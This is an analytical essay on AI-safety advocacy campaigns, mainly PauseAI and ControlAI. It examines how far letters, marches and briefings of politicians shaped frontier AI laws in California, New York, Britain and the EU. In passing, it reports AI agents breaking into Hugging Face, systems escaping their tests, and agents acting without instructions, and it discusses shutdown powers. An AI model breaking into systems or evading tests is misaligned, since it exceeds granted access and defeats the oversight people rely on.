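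Her argument raises a problem for emailing tools. Da Rui and Fournes say that politicians judge constituents' letters more by the effort behind them than by their prose, because the writer had to find out whom to contact and decide what to say. But PauseAI's Activoice tool lets a supporter send a personalized email in under a minute. The easier PauseAI makes it to write, the less each letter reveals about its sender. A thousand quick emails may still be worth more than ten careful ones, and an organizer can invite the senders to a meeting.

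Madestam and colleagues doubt that their results came from politicians learning about local opinion from crowd size. A politician who knows it rained should realize that a small crowd is weak evidence of local opinion. Even if she misread the crowd at first, later polls and elections should have corrected her, yet the effect on House votes did not fade. Lohmann's account could still be right about other protests, and politicians may not think about the weather this carefully.

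Field experiments suggest that contact from constituents can change votes on a bill. In 2006 the political scientist Daniel Bergan worked with groups campaigning for smoke-free workplaces in New Hampshire. He randomly chose which state legislators would receive emails from supporters, and those legislators were more likely to vote for the bill. Bergan and Richard Cole later ran a similar experiment in Michigan, where phone calls from constituents made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support a bill against bullying in schools.

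These results are encouraging for a small campaign, but the settings were favorable. New Hampshire's House has 400 members, each with only about 3,300 constituents, so a few emails represent a noticeable share of the voters. A member of Congress represents more than 700,000 people and has staff who sort the mail. Neither bill threatened an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars invested in it.

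### Why 200,000 letter writers achieved more than a million marchers

Three large campaigns show how weakly numbers alone predict the result.

| Campaign | Largest count of participants | Share of the population | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Big Ask, Britain, 2005–2008 | about 200,000 people wrote to MPs | 0.3% | Parliament passed the Climate Change Act |
| Nuclear freeze, United States, 1980–1984 | up to 1 million marched in New York | 0.4% | The House passed a resolution with no legal force |
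| Opposition to the Iraq war, Britain, 2003 | 750,000 to 2 million marched in London | 1.3–3.4% | Britain joined the invasion |

The Big Ask had about 310 letter writers for each MP. The same number in every American House district would take about 135,000 people. According to lgonza and a co-author, the campaign launched in May 2005, the government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and the bill became law in November 2008. It was the first national law of its kind. Along the way, 412 MPs showed support by signing an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that rarely leads to a debate, so their signatures alone committed them to little.

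The nuclear freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982, as many as a million people marched in New York. That November, freeze proposals passed in eight of the nine states that voted on them. The House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, but voted to fund the new MX missile later that month. The Senate rejected the freeze, and President Reagan, who opposed it, won 49 states in 1984. In 1987 he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much of that was due to the movement and how much to the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

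In London on February 15, 2003, police counted at least 750,000 people marching against an invasion of Iraq, while organizers claimed up to two million. The higher figure would be 3.4 percent of the British population, almost exactly the share required by the 3.5 percent rule. Prime Minister Tony Blair went ahead with the invasion anyway. In a huge rebellion that March, 139 MPs from his own party supported an amendment saying the case for war was not yet proven, but most Conservatives voted with him.

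Competition between the parties probably explains much of the difference. David Cameron became Conservative leader in 2005, wanted to show that his party had changed, and backed the climate bill. Labour then risked looking less green than the Conservatives. In 2003 both large parties supported the war, so a Labour voter who opposed it could not punish Blair by switching to the Conservatives.

The demands also differed. The climate law set targets that later governments would have to meet, so ministers could take credit immediately and leave much of the burden to their successors. Blair would have had to abandon a promise to the United States within five weeks. Reagan could not have delivered a freeze without Soviet agreement, whatever American voters wanted.

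Friends of the Earth also kept its campaign going for more than three years, while the London march, though enormous, lasted a day. The campaign asked for a specific bill, and three MPs from different parties introduced a version of it in July 2005, so constituents could ask their own MPs a yes-or-no question about it.

Three cases can't show which of these differences mattered most, and climate change was already a mainstream concern in 2005. Still, the cases suggest that a campaign of a few hundred thousand people could more realistically aim for a British law on frontier AI than for a treaty. Like the nuclear freeze, a treaty banning superintelligence would need the agreement of a rival government that the campaign's supporters can't vote out.

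### Briefing politicians one at a time

ControlAI tried to win over British politicians without first recruiting a large number of public supporters. In December 2024 it had no contacts in Parliament. Its staff wrote to politicians, offered each a briefing on the risk of extinction, and asked those they persuaded to sign a statement, then to speak publicly and take action in Parliament. By May 5, 2026, sixteen months later, 125 had signed. About three ControlAI employees worked on this directly, so each gained roughly 31 signatures a year.

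Ninety-three of the 125 signatories sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. That makes about 47 MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. The signatories have helped bring about two debates in the Lords, but a bill needs a majority in the Commons.

ControlAI says that 48.5 percent of the politicians it briefs go on to sign. The figure excludes politicians who already supported the campaign and those who signed by email or before the conversation started, so it is a fair measure of what a briefing adds. But politicians who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the invitation, so ControlAI shouldn't expect to persuade half of the rest.

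lgonza and a co-author, whose group has close ties to ControlAI, compared this record with eight other British campaigns. They concluded that ControlAI had recruited politicians at close to the fastest rate they found, with fewer staff and advantages than any comparable campaign. ControlAI had a chance to comment on their draft. The table shows five of the eight, with yearly rates calculated from the totals. The others recruited voters, local councillors, or MPs who organized among themselves.

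| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Time | Politicians per year | MPs per year | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 35 | A statement in favor of binding AI regulation |
| Zero Hour | 246 | about 5.5 years | 45 | about 35 | A specific climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 87 | 87 | A referendum on membership of the European Union |
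| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 | A motion calling for a climate law |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130+ at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 9 | Broad environmental principles |
| Results UK | 375+ | 40 years | 9 | not separated | Membership of parliamentary groups on poverty and health |

ControlAI looks less exceptional if we count only MPs, who decide whether most bills pass. It recruited MPs at about the same rate as Zero Hour, which had one or two people working on Parliament and more than 75,000 registered supporters who put pressure on their own MPs. The People's Pledge and the Big Ask recruited MPs much faster. Zero Hour's rate is an average over a longer period, and campaigns usually win the most easily persuaded MPs first, so its early rate was probably higher.

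The other campaigns also started with more help. A poll showed that 61 percent of the public favored an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff. ControlAI, by contrast, was asking politicians to endorse an idea most of them had never heard of.

How hard it is to agree to each request is partly a matter of judgment. lgonza and the co-author rate the commitment ControlAI requests as "high" and the Big Ask's as moderate to high. Politicians who warn publicly about extinction risk ridicule. But MPs who sign ControlAI's statement are asking the government to keep Labour's 2024 manifesto promise of binding regulation, so Labour MPs who sign are supporting their own party's policy. Zero Hour asked MPs to back a particular bill, which the government might oppose.

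The signatories may want different things from each other and from ControlAI. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the effort in Parliament. She told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. PauseAI's marchers would probably welcome the recognition and guardrails but not the investment.

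Ahmed reported at the end of July that more than 125 lawmakers backed the campaign. If ControlAI had kept recruiting lawmakers at its earlier rate, it would have had almost 150 by then, so recruitment may have slowed, or Ahmed may have used an older figure.

The method has spread quickly to other countries, where briefings have gotten politicians' attention with little staff time. In Canada, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and ControlAI credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings at which its own staff testified. In the United States, the equivalent of just over one full-time employee briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff at more than 90 offices, in about the same time.

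### Do persuaded politicians act without pressure from voters?

Da Rui and Fournes think ControlAI's approach of briefing politicians will run into a limit. They imagine a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who believes a ControlAI expert's briefing but does nothing, because acting would mean fighting a powerful industry and no voter has ever written to her about AI. They say something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. They want to provide that support and leave most of the briefing to groups like ControlAI.

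This account is plausible, but Bricmont's remark is weak evidence for it, because a politician who doesn't want to spend time on an issue can politely say that she is waiting for the public. Another MEP at the conference, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through Parliament, suggested extending the code of practice for general-purpose AI so that it could restrict development once systems passed certain capability levels. This was only a suggestion, but he made it before any large group of voters had asked for it.

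A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post gave a stronger counterexample. The US executive branch had banned Fable, one of Anthropic's models, although no visible group of voters had demanded it. The commenter thought that people in the AI safety community with White House contacts probably had much more influence than a movement did. The commenter also suggested that surveys might be enough to show legislators and candidates what the public wants, although civil servants would care less.

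Survey results can influence legislators even when nobody marches or writes a letter. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote the way their constituents wanted. But American politicians already have polls showing that about two-thirds of adults want more AI regulation, and a poll doesn't show which of those people would change their vote over it.

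Fournes replied that he and da Rui had not meant to claim that politicians never act without organized voters, which he said would be too strong. He still thought organized voters were necessary for a lasting pause agreed on by several countries, because such a pause would go against the interests of a rich industry and of governments that want to lead in AI. He also argued that if one president can ban a model overnight without public support, another can lift the ban just as quickly.

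This narrower claim is more convincing. Da Rui and Fournes accept that governments have agreed to international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without much public pressure. But few companies had billions of dollars at stake in cloning people, so governments gave up little by stopping it.

Another commenter doubted whether PauseAI was organizing voters in the right countries, since it has no branch of its own in the United States or China. The commenter guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a treaty would be about three times as likely to go through if it started with American officials as with Australian ones. A director of PauseAI Australia answered that Australia trades heavily with China and has good relations with the United States, so it could press both. If the commenter's guess is even roughly right, the same number of volunteers would do more for a treaty in the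 United States than in Australia.

In Britain, a vote on a measure the government opposes would be the best test of whether briefings are enough, because party managers, known as whips, tell MPs how to vote and can damage the careers of those who disobey. By May 2026, the data-center amendment that ControlAI advised on had not reached a vote, and the government had not passed an AI law of its own. ControlAI's British supporters have sent a little over 10,000 emails, or about 15 per MP, while the Big Ask had 310 letter writers per MP. An MP who has received 15 emails and a good briefing can probably still vote as the whips instruct without worrying about losing her seat.

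PauseAI UK hopes eventually to have 20 volunteers in each constituency who would all meet their MP together. That would take 13,000 people, or about one Briton in 5,000. By Lohmann's reasoning, 20 constituents who each gave up an afternoon should count for more than many more one-minute emails. The MP would also have to explain her vote to them in person.

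## What binding rules have passed and what campaigns contributed

Since 2025, several American states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers, and none of those laws followed a large march. Britain has had some of the largest AI marches but has no dedicated frontier AI law, and the United States has none at the federal level. A campaign that asked for a law will usually claim some credit when it passes, so it helps to have a way to check that claim.

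### A test for giving credit

A campaign deserves credit for a law if it acted before the decision, if the people deciding responded to it, and if the law would probably have failed without it. Timing is easy to check. Lawmakers sometimes adopt a campaign's wording or say what changed their minds, which shows that they responded. It is much harder to tell whether companies, party politics or an alarming incident would have produced the same law anyway.

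Suppose a bill has a 60 percent chance of passing without a campaign and an 80 percent chance with one. If it passes, the chance that the campaign made the difference is

*(80 − 60) ÷ 80 = 25%*

This assumes the campaign never lost the bill any votes. In real cases nobody knows the 60 percent, so the answer is always partly a judgment. A campaign can also deserve credit for strengthening a law that would have passed anyway, or for stopping a bad one.

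| State bill | What it required of developers | How the text changed |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | A safety plan, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, and no release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Its author dropped a new state agency and limited lawsuits before harm occurred |
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Legislators removed outside audits |
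| New York RAISE Act, signed December 2025, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours | The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models went, and the highest fine fell from $30 million to $3 million |

### California's veto and second attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Three advocacy groups, including the youth organization Encode Justice, sponsored it. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed another. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Wiener made several changes that Anthropic had asked for, and the company then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

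Campaigners persuaded both houses to pass the bill by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and could give the public a false sense of security.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations for transparency and incident reporting. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Encode was again a sponsor, Anthropic endorsed the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it. There might well have been no bill without the sponsors, so they pass the test better than anyone else in this section. But they won with a few professional organizations and some well-chosen signatories, and they had to give up most of what made SB 1047 strict.

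SB 53's full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest fine for a violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest of these companies. Each company writes its own framework and may change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

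### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors had asked for one national standard instead of many state laws, though Amodei opposed the moratorium. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

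Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 260 state legislators, 17 Republican governors and more than 100 organizations. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz, then withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since once the compromise had collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the provision he had championed. The vote imposed no duties on developers, but it left states free to impose them.

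Campaign groups acted in time and helped to organize the opposition, but state officials were defending their own powers and would probably have fought anyway. In Wilson's terms, both sides had a few people with a great deal to lose, so the vote is weak evidence that a diffuse public can beat the industry by itself.

### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, then spent six months negotiating with Governor Kathy Hochul while industry groups lobbied against it. In December, more than 150 parents urged her to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it only after the legislature's leaders agreed to replace much of the text with language close to that of California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

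The parents acted before the decision but did not get what they asked for. Supporters did keep the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The bill's sponsors probably deserve more credit for keeping the deadline than any outside group.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026 with support from both OpenAI and Anthropic. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds audits by outside experts, which California legislators had removed from SB 53. Company support makes it harder to credit campaigners, because a bill that its targets accept might pass with little outside pressure. A developer that already has to comply in California loses little if another state copies the law, and it gains if the alternative is different rules in each state. Still, the companies might have had no reason to accept any such law if campaigners hadn't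 first made stricter ones seem possible.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with who would carry out such checks. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers that chose certification some protection from lawsuits. The non-profit Fathom promoted this approach. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow independence rules. Neither bill, as introduced, would have forced a developer to accept an audit.

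### Britain's missing bill

Despite its manifesto promise, Labour left the expected AI bill out of its announcements after winning the 2024 election (Raconteur, *new cyber security and resilience bill sets sights on ransomware*). Campaigners therefore tried to add AI powers to a computer network security bill that the government was already taking through Parliament.

On March 18, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a ControlAI supporter, proposed new clause 12 (NC12), which lgonza and a co-author say he drafted with ControlAI's input. The clause would have allowed the government to create a power to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. Data-center operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises. A minister who ordered a shutdown would have had to report to Parliament within seven days,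 and operators could have gone to the High Court if officials stepped in to enforce the rules. The full text is in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued that the power would also help if the government believed somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The wording offers little support for this, because an emergency required an actual compromise of important computer systems, caused at least partly by an AI system available to many people in Britain or to essential services. Read literally, that excludes an unreleased model still in training, even if it looks dangerous.

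Eleven MPs from three parties backed NC12, but the government did not. MPs debated it with many other proposals on June 16. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, and NC12 is not among them. MPs rejected all three, the closest by 84 votes, so NC12 would almost certainly have lost in a vote.

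ControlAI can fairly claim credit for getting the amendment written and proposed, and it helped bring about the two debates in the House of Lords. PauseAI UK believes that three MPs used its notes in a December 2025 debate, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, proposed the group's suggested amendment to the same bill. Neither the amendments nor the debates placed a duty on any AI company.

The government began to act after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. By September 4, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). In the Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency powers much like NC12's, which he called a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). ControlAI lists him among its supporters.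 Another peer, Lionel Tarassenko, wanted to give the government's AI Security Institute statutory powers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* traces his amendments to incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

Ministers sent mixed signals that autumn. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer Breese quotes thought this was overstated, because a developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit but isn't forbidden to train.

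By October 13 Narayan was promising to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organization, replied that the announcement contained no new power, timetable or duty for developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Six days later the government proposed its own AI amendment. It would help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, and secondary legislation would set out the details after a consultation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

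Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticized the amendment from the other side. She wrote that ministers would gain very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their models and punish those that refused, and she objected that Parliament would probably have one day to examine it. She also feared that companies would delay their models in Britain, and cited research that they had already delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases there compared with the United States. Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own, so it depends on those releases, including for its cyber defenses.

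ControlAI had asked for emergency powers four months before the break-in, so the timing supports the claim that it had some influence. But the incidents gave ministers a reason to act on cybersecurity even without lobbying, and a suitable bill was already before Parliament. ControlAI probably made it easier for peers to respond quickly with a shutdown proposal. The case that it caused the government's own amendment is much weaker.

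### Where Britain stood at the end of November

On November 18 a committee of MPs went much further than the government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop unsafe development. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause high-risk training, ban a model's deployment or suspend a service. The AI Security Institute would give technical advice, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*).

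The committee recommends something very close to binding oversight as campaigners understand it. Labour MPs hold a majority on the committee, but the government can still decline the advice. The committee cited recent incidents and testimony from former employees of AI companies, who described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged staff from raising concerns. These former employees may therefore have influenced the report more than marchers did.

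On November 30, nine days after the London march to Downing Street, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be open about risks and work with the AI Security Institute in the meantime.

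The march came first, but it clearly passes only the timing part of the test. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's view to conversations with the institute and with the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Hassabis, whom he had spoken to two days earlier. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was also recovering from a cyberattack that Burnham said AI tools had enabled. ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office, but that was before Burnham became Prime Minister.

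### Washington and the voluntary accord

Congress has considered several bills but has not passed a frontier safety law. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models for government evaluation before deploying them. A bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act followed in July 2026. Ahmed reported its introduction within days of OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, so the incident is the most likely reason for its timing, although ControlAI had been briefing members of Congress for months.

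The executive branch has preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the voluntary agreement "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. In October three federal agencies published ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instructions. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) notes that these practices are also voluntary.

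Companies may take voluntary steps partly to avoid a law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modeled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). Suppose a law would be worth $100 million to the public, and organizing to win it would cost $40 million. If companies voluntarily provide $65 million of the benefit, the law would add only $35 million, which is less than the cost of organizing. The public then gets more protection than it had, but less than the law would have given. Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for the model in American factories, which cut toxic emissions faster in states with more members of environmental groups.

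Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested the same idea with experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). When people learned that companies had voluntarily adopted modest environmental measures, they became less supportive of stricter government rules. If the same is true of AI, the accord could reduce support for the campaigns without changing much inside the companies.

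There is no clear sign of that yet. Irreplaceable's walkout came three weeks after the accord, and the October poll in Georgia still found strong support for more regulation. The accord may still have had a small effect, and many people may never have heard of it.

Voluntary steps can also make a law easier to pass. Several large developers had published safety frameworks before California required them, which made it hard to argue that writing one was impossible. The accord could do the same for outside audits. Asking each company to publish its auditor's findings would help campaigners, because a refusal would be a good argument for making audits compulsory.

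### A pause treaty

No country has signed a treaty to pause frontier AI, so no one can be credited with achieving one. Burnham's proposed compact is the closest proposal on an official agenda. Its four principles cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. None of them calls for a halt to training, so governments could agree to all four and still let their companies continue.

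Even that would be difficult. The G20 includes the United States and China, but Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September that AI needed only a "STRONG AND SMART" president. British campaigners may have more influence over what Burnham proposes than over whether the United States accepts it. They have about a year before the summit to press him for a limit on training.

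### What can happen after a win

A law can weaken after it passes. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on August 2, 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year delay. The European Commission at first refused, then proposed a postponement that November. The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties were due to start. It moved the start to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

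Lobbying only partly explains the postponement. Companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow, but the EU didn't publish its reference to the first of them until October 14, more than two months after the original deadline. The public was paying close attention to AI that July, but mostly to systems escaping their tests, and few people were watching the rules on hiring software. The postponement was a partial retreat, since it didn't change the Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Campaigners who want to protect a law need someone to follow routine work, such as that of standards committees, while everyone else is watching the latest incident.

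Opponents can also try another route after they lose. Supporters of state AI laws defeated a proposed moratorium on them in the Senate, 99 to 1. Five months later, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major American reforms after they passed. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many special exemptions, eroded as Congress added new ones. Airline deregulation lasted, partly because it changed the industry so much that few companies could go back. Patashnik concluded that a reform is more likely to last when it creates groups with a stake in keeping it. Requiring outside audits of AI might create such a group, since auditing firms would lose business if a legislature repealed the requirement. The British committee already sees AI testing as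 a possible export industry.

How supporters feel about a partial success affects whether they stay involved. In a study published in 2013, Nicole Tausch and Julia Becker surveyed German students before and after protests against tuition fees that had mixed results. Students who felt proud of what the protests had achieved believed more strongly that protest worked and were more willing to protest again. Anger at what the protests had failed to achieve also made students more willing to protest again. The survey measured only intentions, but it suggests that a campaign should celebrate a weak law and specify what the law lacks.

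An organization can lose most of its members after a more complete victory. The main American women's suffrage association claimed about two million members when women won the vote in 1920, but only a small fraction of them joined its successor, the League of Women Voters. The abortion-rights movement did better after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision in 1973. In *The Pro-Choice Movement* (1991), the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg attributed its survival largely to organizations with paid staff and formal procedures, which could keep working when volunteers lost interest. Opponents' efforts to reverse the decision also gave supporters a reason to return.

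AI campaigns can expect similar opposition, but many rely on volunteers and short-term grants. After a law passes, someone still has to read the companies' incident reports, check that the regulator has enough engineers, and rally supporters again if a legislature proposes a delay.
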